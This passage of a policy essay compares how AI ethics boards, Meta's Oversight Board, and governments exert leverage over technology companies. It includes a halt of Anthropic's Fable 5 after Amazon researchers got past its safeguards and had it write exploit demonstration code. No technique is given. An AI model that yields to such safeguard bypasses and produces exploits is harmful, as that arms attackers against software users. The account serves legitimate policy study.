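The old board might have allowed a trial like this. It had never called for a permanent ban, and it had promised to reconsider once its conditions for ending the pause were met. Axon could have overruled a refusal, but an intact board could still have examined the test results and published its own view on whether the technology was ready. Without that board, Axon, which wanted to end the pause, judged for itself whether it was time to do so.

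There are few signs that outside advice now has a larger role at Axon. When the company gave Kentucky's legislators written evidence on licence-plate readers in September 2026, it cited its own Responsible Innovation Framework but not the council (Axon (2026)). This is weak evidence, because Axon may have had no reason to mention the council. Overall, the changes since 2022 have left outsiders with less access to Axon's plans and less freedom to report on them. The resignations may have helped to keep the Taser drone off the market for more than four years, but Axon also lost a board that had influenced several other products.

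### Google's council never had a chance to object

Critics of AI ethics boards often cite Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council as a check that failed. Walker (2019) announced the council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members were to meet four times that year, starting in April, to discuss difficult questions under Google's AI principles, such as the use of face recognition. Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The council could not block a product or require Google to respond to its advice.

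Google had invited Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, to join its AI ethics council, and many employees objected to her views on gay and transgender people. Almost 2,500 people signed a staff petition for her removal, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Another invited member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to join. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google abolished it before it had met.

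Google abandoned the council because of a dispute over who should advise it, before the members had given any advice. The case therefore doesn't show how a company treats a board that opposes it, but it does show that an outside board can depend on the company's employees as well as its managers. According to TIME, Google had written its AI principles after a staff revolt over military work. A year later, employee opposition helped to end the council that was supposed to apply those principles.

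The philosopher Luciano Floridi, another of the eight, agreed that inviting James had been a mistake but did not resign. He thought resignation might become the only option if he failed to make a difference, but doubted that "resigning before even trying" was the best choice. Staying in the hope of future influence made sense as long as Google intended to keep the council, but Google closed it within days.

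### Twitter and the homeland security board

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, created in 2016, lasted much longer. By 2022 it included around a hundred independent groups and experts who advised on harassment, child safety, suicide and similar issues. They had no power over individual posts and could not veto company policy.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 8 December three members of its Trust and Safety Council resigned publicly and warned that users' safety was declining under him. Four days later, shortly before a scheduled meeting, Twitter dissolved the whole council by email, saying it was looking for better ways to get outside advice. Musk had promised in October to set up a new council on content moderation, and said he would not make major content decisions or restore banned accounts before it met. He never formed it, and in November he restored Donald Trump's account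 after a poll of users.

The timing makes it look as if Musk punished the council for the resignations, but he had already dismissed about half of Twitter's staff and might have closed the council anyway. The objection came from three members, not from a vote of the whole council, yet the other members also lost their seats. A few resignations can end a board if the company no longer values the credibility its advisers provide.

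The US homeland security department's AI Safety and Security Board ended for a different reason. The department appointed it in April 2024 on President Joe Biden's instructions. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with academics and civil rights leaders. They advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, but could not order companies to do anything. In November the department published voluntary recommendations developed with the board.

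On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the department's acting head dismissed all members of its advisory committees. The AI board had not publicly opposed the department. The same order emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had been much more combative. In 2024 that board had blamed Microsoft's poor security for an intrusion in which hackers linked to China read American officials' email. Its members were investigating another Chinese operation, against telephone companies, when they lost their seats.

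A board that had criticised a powerful company and one that had mostly helped the industry ended on the same day. A change of government explains both outcomes better than anything either board had done. The department invited former members to reapply but did not announce a successor to the AI board at the time.

### When a board has votes to lose

In June 2025, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and named eight replacements two days later. American law ties insurance coverage to the committee's recommendations, which gave Kennedy a reason to replace its members rather than abolish it. Axon's advisory board had no such legal role, so the company could operate without one.

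In the same month, 11 of the 12 members resigned from the board that oversees Fulbright scholarships, an international exchange programme. They accused the Trump administration of unlawfully rejecting scholars they had selected. They gave up more than Axon's advisers had, because the law gave them the final choice of scholars and the president appoints their successors. They could have stayed and kept voting, but they believed the administration was already ignoring their votes and did not want to appear to approve of its actions.

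## Narrowing the remit and the budget: Meta's Oversight Board

Like the vaccine committee and the Fulbright board, Meta's Oversight Board makes some decisions that bind the organisation it oversees, but it also gives advice that Meta may refuse. Because the same members deal with the same company in both roles, the board's history helps show how much difference a binding power makes.

### Binding rulings and optional advice

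In October 2019, Facebook (now Meta) created the trust that funds the board. People who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to review a decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can also refer cases. Five members hear a standard case and aim to decide it within 90 days. Under the board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta then has seven days to carry out the ruling, unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on them only if it decides it has the technical capacity.

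A standard ruling usually comes with policy recommendations. Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days but can reject them. Meta can also ask the board for an advisory opinion on a broader question, but is not required to.

Panels decide cases under Meta's content rules and values. When Meta rewrites a rule, later panels have to use the new version, so the company can change the outcome of future cases without altering the board's powers. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, members also weigh Meta's human rights commitments, which gives them some room to object to a rule.

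A law review article, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, argues that even the rulings "technically bind no one", because the board has no legal authority beyond what Meta chose to give it. In the trust agreement, Meta says only that it "intend[s]" to follow decisions on individual content, so the rulings are binding only in the sense that Meta has publicly promised to obey them.

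The members are still better protected than Axon's advisers were. Meta cannot dismiss them, and the trustees can do so only for breaches of a code of conduct. Meta may amend the part of the bylaws that sets out its own obligations, but it needs two-thirds of the members to consent before it can take away an authority it has granted.

The Board's funding is less secure. Under the trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026), Meta may refuse the trustees' requests for more money "in its sole and absolute discretion". Meta cannot take back what it has paid in, and if the trustees decide that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, the remainder goes to organisations that protect free expression.

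Meta also appoints the trustees, who share control of the budget with the board's co-chairs. It can make a trustee resign without giving a reason in the last six months of any term, and in the opening months of a second or later term. An amendment of December 2025 appears to have lengthened that opening period from six months to twelve. Second and later terms last three years, so the change would let Meta remove a trustee during half of such a term, up from a third.

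### Trump's suspension in 2021

Facebook blocked President Donald Trump's accounts on 6 January 2021, after he praised rioters who had stormed the US Capitol. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely". Two weeks later it asked the board whether the block was right, and how it should treat political leaders in general.

On 5 May the Oversight Board upheld the suspension but rejected its indefinite length. Facebook's rules allowed it to suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently, but did not provide for indefinite suspension. Facebook had set no rule for restoring the accounts and wanted the board to decide. The board declined, accusing the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities, and gave it six months to choose and justify a defined penalty.

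The ruling therefore required Facebook to reconsider, but let the company choose the new penalty. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, replied the same day in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook’s Decision to Suspend Donald Trump’s Accounts* (2021) that the accounts would stay suspended for the time being and that the board's recommendations were "not binding". A month later, well before the deadline, Facebook set the suspension at two years.

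Facebook (2021) counted 19 recommendations in the decision. It promised to carry out 15 in full and one in part, was still assessing two, and refused one. It also stopped treating politicians' statements as inherently newsworthy. Just Security's *A Deeper Dive* noted that the board congratulated the company, but argued that Facebook had conceded less than it seemed to. A writer for Lawfare called Facebook's responses "largely milquetoast" and the two-year suspension a distraction from them.

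The most awkward recommendation asked Facebook to examine openly whether its own design and policies had contributed to the false claim of a stolen election and the violence that followed. Facebook replied that elected officials should investigate, according to Tech Policy Press' *Facebook says elected officials should investigate its role in January 6*.

The ruling was a mild test of whether Facebook would obey the board, despite the enormous publicity. Facebook had asked for the ruling, the board mostly agreed with what the company had done, and the company chose the new penalty itself.

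### Hun Sen's account in 2023

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened in a live-streamed speech to "beat up" opponents and "send gangsters" to their homes. Meta left the video on Facebook despite complaints. In June the Oversight Board overturned that decision and urged Meta to suspend his Facebook page and Instagram account for six months. The board had never before told Meta to shut down a government leader's account, according to Radio Free Asia's *Meta rejects its oversight board’s advice to suspend Hun Sen’s Facebook account*. In Trump's case, it had reviewed a suspension that Facebook had already imposed.

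Only the order to remove the video was binding, probably because the case concerned one video, whereas in Trump's case Facebook had asked the board to review the suspension. What Meta must obey therefore depends partly on what the board is asked to review.

Meta took the video down a few weeks before a national election. Hun Sen left Facebook for a time, told his followers to switch to TikTok or Telegram, and proposed banning Facebook in Cambodia, according to JURIST's *Meta refuses to suspend Facebook account of former Cambodia PM Hun Sen* (2023).

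On 28 August Meta refused to suspend the accounts, arguing that a suspension "outside our regular enforcement framework" would be inconsistent with its policies (Reuters, *Meta rejects recommendation to suspend former Cambodia PM from Facebook*, 2023). This did not really answer the board, which was asking Meta to go beyond its usual penalties. Meta also declined or postponed about half a dozen other recommendations, VOA Khmer reported.

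The next day Cambodia announced that Meta could continue operating in the country, but barred all 22 members of the board from visiting. Meta clearly benefited from refusing, although that doesn't prove it refused for this reason.

The board kept working on account penalties after the refusal over Hun Sen, and its casework on them has since grown. In a decision on violent threats analysed by SMEX, a digital rights group, it again recommended "a significant but time-bound suspension". It also revealed that Facebook suspends repeat offenders for increasingly long periods, while Instagram does not. In late 2025 the board took on its first review of how Meta disables accounts, which Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) listed among the highlights of Meta's half-year. In June 2026 the board found "serious questions" about due process in Meta's bans, according to MediaPost's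 *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

### The new rules of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme. It would also relax hate-speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ people, and remove many kinds of rule-breaking posts only after a user reported them.

Meta did not consult the Oversight Board about the changes, and Zuckerberg reportedly led them himself after meeting Trump, who was about to return to office, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. The board's public reaction fits that account. In April 2025 it complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had published nothing about any prior study of their effect on human rights, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's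 Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*.

No binding rule prevented Meta from making the change. Unlike Axon, Meta had kept the right to decide when to ask for advice. The change also affected more posts than years of individual rulings could.

The board responded through its casework. Paolo Carozza, a board member who later became a co-chair, said it was already dealing with the rewritten rules (Engadget, *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*). That April, the board criticized both the end of fact-checking and the looser rules on immigration and gender identity (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*).

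Later in the year, Meta did seek the board's advice on how to introduce Community Notes outside the United States. The feature lets users add context to posts. By then Meta had ended its fact-checking in the United States, so the board was advising on how to extend the new approach.

Rulings on individual posts still had some effect. After Meta relaxed its rules on immigration, the Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the deepfake of a British politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. Meta can narrow its rules, but the Board's panels still interpret the rules that remain.

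### What the compliance figures measure

According to Engadget, the board issued more than 200 decisions in a little over five years, or roughly three a month, out of millions of requests. Some of these may be summary decisions, which the board issues after Meta has already admitted its mistake, so the total probably overstates how often the board has forced Meta to give way.

Meta and the board each published figures on the board's recommendations. Turner, writing for Meta, reported that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, counting refusals as responses. The board calculated that Meta had agreed to "at least some changes" on 75% of its recommendations, Engadget reported. If that share applies to all 326, Meta agreed to some change on about 245 and to none on about 80. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reported that Meta had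 "implemented" about 75%, which is a stronger claim than the board's.

Meta and the board both have reasons to prefer a high figure. Meta can present it as proof that it listens, and the board can use it to show that it is worth funding. Under the bylaws, Meta decides on future funding partly from the trust's reports about how well the board works. The board also needs information from Meta to check whether a promised change has happened, and Platformer's *Oversight Board* notes that Meta "isn't always forthcoming".

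A simple percentage also gives every recommendation the same weight. Suppose a board makes four recommendations, three that would cost the company 1 unit each and one that would cost it 10. If the company adopts only the first three, it has accepted 75% of the recommendations but only 23% of the total cost (3/13).

The known examples suggest that Meta's record leans this way. Its changes include more specific notices for users whose posts it removes after government requests, and new labels for AI-generated content. In one year, Meta notified users in 9% more government-request cases on Facebook and 16% more on Instagram, according to Turner. Notices and labels are real improvements, but they are also fairly easy for a company to accept. Meta's decision to stop treating politicians' words as inherently newsworthy was harder because it risked conflict with powerful people.

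Meta rejected the board's recommendations that it review its part in the events of 6 January and suspend Hun Sen. It has also left another demanding recommendation unmet for years. After Brazil's election of October 2022, the board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election protections work. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published only counts of activity, such as the number of accounts removed. Proper measures would have been embarrassing that autumn, because Meta had just removed an account belonging to the American protest movement No Kings by mistake and wrongly applied its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

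These are only a few of more than 300 recommendations, and journalists write more about refusals than about changes such as a redesigned notice. Settling the question would require estimating how hard each recommendation was for Meta to accept. On the available evidence, Meta has accepted a few that were hard for it, but its refusals mostly involve recommendations that would have required it to confront a government or expose its own failures.

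### The budget

Meta gave the trust $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, according to the Oversight Board. In 2024, Meta promised at least $30 million a year for the next three years.

In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Staff expected more layoffs, and Meta was sending the board fewer cases and policy questions. The cuts don't necessarily break the 2024 promise, since earlier budgets may have been well above the minimum. A Meta spokesperson told Engadget that the company had committed to funding the board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed". By then, however, Meta had paid only half of its 2028 contribution, which was already smaller than earlier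 ones.

On 28 May the board announced additional funding to keep it running through 2028. Reuters put the amount at $13 million, about five months of funding at the minimum rate promised in 2024, on top of money already committed. Meta also renewed its promises to refer difficult cases, seek advice on broad policy questions and answer recommendations publicly (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*).

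Changes at Meta explain the cuts at least as well as a wish to punish the board for its criticism in April 2025. Meta wanted to save money for its AI data centres and was moving moderation from people to automated systems. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) described a year in which the company had dismantled much of its moderation infrastructure. Clegg, one of the board's strongest supporters inside Meta, had left in 2025. The board would probably have lost money even if it had praised every decision Meta made.

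The members still criticise Meta in public, most recently over the October 2026 elections, so their dependence on Meta's money has evidently not silenced them. It could still have made them more careful about which cases they choose or how far they push, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

### Meta's veto over new clients

The board could depend less on Meta by finding other clients. Its members are increasingly interested in advising AI companies, and some of those companies have privately signalled that they are open to it, a source told Engadget. One member, Suzanne Nossel, published an analysis arguing that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, needed the kind of oversight the board gives Meta. In December 2025 Carozza described the talks with AI companies as "really preliminary".

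The trust's purpose covers decisions about content on "one or more online platforms", so it already extends beyond Meta. But working for AI companies would require changes to the board's legal documents, which Meta has to approve. The board raised the matter in autumn 2025, and Meta had not agreed by April 2026. Meta had readily accepted an earlier amendment that let the trust fund a new body to settle moderation disputes in Europe.

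Meta has understandable reasons to hesitate. Board members have received confidential briefings about its systems, and it now competes with the companies they want to advise. But Meta has also encouraged the board for years to look for money elsewhere, and it in effect has a veto over the most promising source.

Carozza promised in May to share the board's lessons with AI developers. Giving talks and publishing advice probably needs no amendment, but it would not bring in regular income as a second client would. Platformer reported a more drastic option, in which the trust would break with Meta and create a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

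### Did small rulings protect the binding power?

Meta carried out the binding parts of the Board's decisions on Trump and Hun Sen. It rejected the Board's advice when accepting it looked damaging, and in 2025 it made its largest policy change without asking the Board for advice.

The Board's binding power may have survived because it is used often, as seems to be the case with powers in some other fields. Each ruling gives Meta's staff more practice in carrying one out, and the bylaws require Meta to keep people assigned to that work. Refusing a ruling would also break a long public record of compliance, and Meta would gain very little by it.

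Another explanation is that Meta made binding only the decisions it could easily accept. It wrote the original rules, excluded private messages and WhatsApp from the board's remit, and kept control of general policy. On this view, Meta would comply just as reliably if the board ruled twice a year.

The two explanations predict much the same record. A binding ruling that seriously harmed Meta's interests could help to separate them, because Meta should defy such a ruling if it had made only low-stakes decisions binding. The Hun Sen video comes closest, since Meta removed a serving prime minister's speech and risked losing access to Cambodia. That is some evidence that the promise to obey itself influences Meta's behavior, but Cambodia is a small market for Meta and this was a single case.

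The board may also have protected itself in 2021 by returning the hardest question to Facebook, whether to restore Trump's accounts or ban him for life. If it had ordered either, it would have risked an open confrontation very early in its existence, as the SADC Tribunal did with its first major case. The members gave a different reason, that choosing penalties was Facebook's job.

A decline in the board's influence on policy is harder to establish. In 2021 Facebook asked for advice about political leaders before revising its rules, whereas in 2025 Meta revised its rules first and then asked for advice on a follow-up question. The slower referrals reported in 2026 also suggest a decline. But Meta was never obliged to ask for advice, and it had already refused to investigate itself in 2021. The events of 2025 may therefore have revealed a limit on the board's influence that existed from the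 start.

The 75% figure can't settle this, because it combines all the years since 2020. Suppose Meta had agreed to changes for 80% of the first 276 recommendations and only 50% of the latest 50. The combined figure would still be 75%. A yearly breakdown would show such a fall, and it would be more useful if it also separated burdensome recommendations from easy ones.

Meta would need the members' consent to take away their binding power, but it can reduce the number of rulings by paying for fewer staff. Slower referrals alone would not stop the board's work, since users send in far more cases than it can hear. But if Meta stops paying after 2028 and the board finds no other funder, the rulings will end once the trust runs out, even if Meta has obeyed every one of them.

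## Orders that are lifted after concessions: governments and AI companies

Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, a government does not depend on the company it oversees for money, and it can legally halt a product. But Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026 each made an AI company withdraw a leading product, then allowed it back within weeks. A government that lifts an order so quickly may have given in or got what it wanted.

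### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the Trump administration. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that the company shared it only with selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

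On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 to a few of those partners and Fable 5 to the general public. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon got around those safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's security team reportedly took the finding to the White House (InfoQ, 2026). Bove, citing Politico, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Those requests presumably came before the order, which would have made them pointless.

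The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

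Commerce gave no details of its security concern in the letter. Two days later, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter was sent.

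### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Commerce had never used one to bar all foreigners from a product already on sale.

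The letter became public on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the letter cited a rule on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The main legal difficulty is whether someone who types a question into Fable receives an export. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users only send and receive text, and never see the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce's bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside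 these rules.

The government's best answer is to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay says the argument is unlikely to succeed, because the rules on releases to foreigners exempt compiled software, even though an expert can, with effort, reconstruct some of the original code from it. Lawfare was more favorable to the government and wrote that there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework", in contrast to the earlier supply-chain designation.

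Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew it a week later. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in effect, though they can make an exception when the government might issue it again. Withdrawing the order therefore made it less likely that a judge would rule on whether it had been lawful.

### What Anthropic disputed and what it conceded

Anthropic complied at once but objected publicly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

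Anthropic took a firmer position on the facts after testing. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, Amazon's method gave an attacker nothing new.

Anthropic still changed the product. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens both requests and answers. The classifier now blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

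Anthropic also made promises that had little to do with Amazon's finding. It will give officials expanded early access to models that markedly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It will also notify the government quickly of significant new ways around its safeguards, set up teams to work on shared priorities, and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic acknowledged that the list mixed existing work with new proposals. It had already worked with federal agencies on testing for nearly two years.

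The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than a hundred American companies and agencies, by Bove's count. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

### Did the government back down?

When Commerce sent the letter, it announced no restart rule, meaning a condition for ending the halt. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, supplied one soon afterwards when he wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem and the controls would then end. Anthropic produced a fix, and the government took part in the work and tested the result. Commerce then lifted the order, so the halt ended much as a planned one would.

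The government was also under pressure. Within three days, ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that a group of cybersecurity executives and experts wanted the order lifted because it could help America's adversaries. On 18 June, members of Congress questioned Lutnick about this new use of export law in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Lutnick may have welcomed a reason to lift the order. When he did, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded him. He mentioned only two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a description broad enough to fit almost any change.

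The terms suggest that Anthropic was under more pressure than the government. It accepted a more irritating product to fix a problem it considered minor, and it added commitments that would outlast the dispute. If the government had merely been looking for a way out, it would not have needed commitments on computing power and research staff. Anthropic had also just filed papers for a stock-market listing, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off.

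The order therefore worked as pressure, but it is much less clear that it made anyone safer. According to Anthropic, the government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they were right about the old ones, the government withdrew two models worldwide over a weakness that a private request for a better filter might have fixed.

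### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models. Instead, on 26 June, two weeks after the order, it previewed them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

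The request OpenAI received before launching GPT-5.6 gave outsiders a way to test one explanation of the Anthropic order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had argued that officials were probably not very frightened by Fable and were pursuing their feud with Anthropic. On that view, they should have left OpenAI alone. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that GPT-5.6 settled whether the treatment was special to Anthropic, but it did so only partly, because Anthropic received an order, and only after its launch. Either a grudge or Amodei's refusal to withdraw Fable when asked could explain this harsher treatment.

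OpenAI agreed to the limits four days before Commerce lifted the order against Anthropic, so the lifting can't have influenced OpenAI's decision. If anything in the Anthropic case did, it was that Anthropic's best models were still offline.

The timing helps explain why a request might have been enough. Suppose a limited preview costs OpenAI half its expected sales of the new model for the twelve days until approval, or six days' worth of sales. Suppose also that refusing might lead to an order like the one Anthropic received, which would cost 18 days' worth. OpenAI does better to agree if it thinks the chance of such an order is above one in three (6/18). Before 12 June, few executives would have put it that high, since the government had never done anything like it. The one-half figure is invented, but even if the preview cost a much larger share of sales, a company that had just seen Fable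 become unavailable might reasonably agree.

### The voluntary framework

The government's plan for early access to new models predates the order against Anthropic. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, a week before Fable's release, and Anthropic had been discussing its approach with officials since about April. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains, the executive order encourages but does not require developers to give the government and "trusted partners" access to models up to 30 days before release. It also expressly does not create any compulsory licence or permit for new models.

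Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author saw that order as a disguised licensing scheme as soon as Trump signed it. The Anthropic case therefore cannot have produced the idea of review before release, but it may have changed the consequences of declining. On 11 June a company that ignored the invitation risked some displeasure, whereas after the evening of 12 June it risked losing its product.

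Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest case that the result is a licence in all but name. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together create a licensing system, though no single step does. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. It reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. By October the framework was still secret, and Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still could not tell which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether a company that signs up may still share its models with foreign governments.

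The administration rejects this description. After CNBC reported in July that officials were now choosing which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a White House official denied that it approves releases at all, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Several facts support the denial:

- OpenAI's announcement presented the limited preview as part of continuing talks with the government, and it may have had its own reasons to keep those talks friendly.
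- Both companies had already restricted their strongest hacking models by choice, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak, so a staged release was becoming normal practice.
- OpenAI did not accept the arrangement as permanent. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, quotes its view that such a process should not become "the long-term default".
- A licensing law would normally set out who must apply, what they must prove and how they can appeal. Nobody has published anything of that sort here.

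In early June Just Security argued that a compulsory permit system without a statute would soon fail in court. A system based on requests does not face that risk until someone refuses one. The public record shows no company refusing since 12 June, so it can't establish whether the framework is optional in practice.

Kessler weakened the official denial when he testified in July, after the order against Anthropic had ended. A congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered with a threat, saying that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order.

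"Licensing in practice" fairly describes OpenAI's position with GPT-5.6, but one well-documented release is not enough evidence to apply the phrase to the whole industry. The Anthropic order probably influenced that release, given the timing and Kessler's remark, but OpenAI has not said that it agreed out of fear.

Unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, the Commerce Department has more authority in practice than in law. Its legal right to control who chats with a model is doubtful, but one company obeyed the department within hours and another changed a launch at its request.

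### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy at the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's terms set 13 as the minimum age. A leak on 20 March had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

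OpenAI blocked Italian users the same day. The industry criticized the Garante's decision, and Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called it disproportionate.

In April the Garante published a list of what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month. OpenAI posted a clearer notice about how it used data, gave Europeans a form to object to training on their data, let people ask it to delete false statements about them, and made Italian users confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. The Garante still wanted a proper age verification system and a public information campaign, but it had set later deadlines for those. Anyone could compare the Garante's list with OpenAI's changes, which was impossible in Anthropic's case.

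The authority kept investigating, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, not being transparent enough, failing to report the leak to the authority and having no age checks. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was disproportionate and nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

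The block produced changes in four weeks, while the fine took 20 months to impose and then did not stand. One reason is that a company under a halt loses customers every day it argues, which pushes it to settle, whereas a company appealing a fine can keep selling. The same pressure probably explains why Anthropic spent June training a classifier. A halt can therefore extract concessions even when its legal basis is weak, because the company may not be able to wait for a judge to rule.

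The annulment cancelled a penalty for past conduct but left in place the European rules that let the Garante restrict a company's use of personal data. The authority had used those rules again in the meantime. In January 2025 it blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose owners had told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. In 2025 it also fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million. The Garante was already unusually assertive before the ChatGPT case, having blocked Replika in February 2023, almost two months before it turned to OpenAI. The later cases therefore show only that lifting the ChatGPT order did not stop it from acting against other companies.

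The Garante's power over OpenAI did shrink, because the company set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the Italian investigation. Under European law, this made the Irish regulator OpenAI's lead authority, and the Garante passed on its file. Nobody had punished the Garante or rewritten its legal powers.

### Why these overseers could act again

Both governments kept their means of oversight after lifting their orders. Nobody dismissed the officials who had issued the orders, cut their budgets or closed their offices. The Garante had a list of changes and an open investigation when ChatGPT returned, and Commerce had new promises from Anthropic. By contrast, OpenAI's directors lost their seats in the settlement that brought Altman back, and Axon disbanded its ethics board soon after the resignations.

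The difference comes mostly from what each overseer needed. OpenAI's board needed employees and Microsoft to have a company left to govern. Commerce and the Garante did not need Anthropic or OpenAI to prosper, and neither company could hire away their staff or choose their successors. State power alone does not explain the difference, since SADC's governments disabled their own tribunal. It also mattered that both companies obeyed immediately, so neither order was tested by open defiance like Zimbabwe's defiance of the Tribunal. DeepSeek's reply suggests that a company with less to lose in a country may be less cooperative.

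Commerce's power is easier to misuse than the Garante's. Commerce answers to the president, while the Garante is independent of the Italian government and published both its reasons and its conditions. Kessler testified that Commerce had sent its letter without asking other departments to review it, a step the rules did not require. Conner gives the example of an administration that lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election but not the other's. Nothing public suggests that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily tell because the framework is secret.

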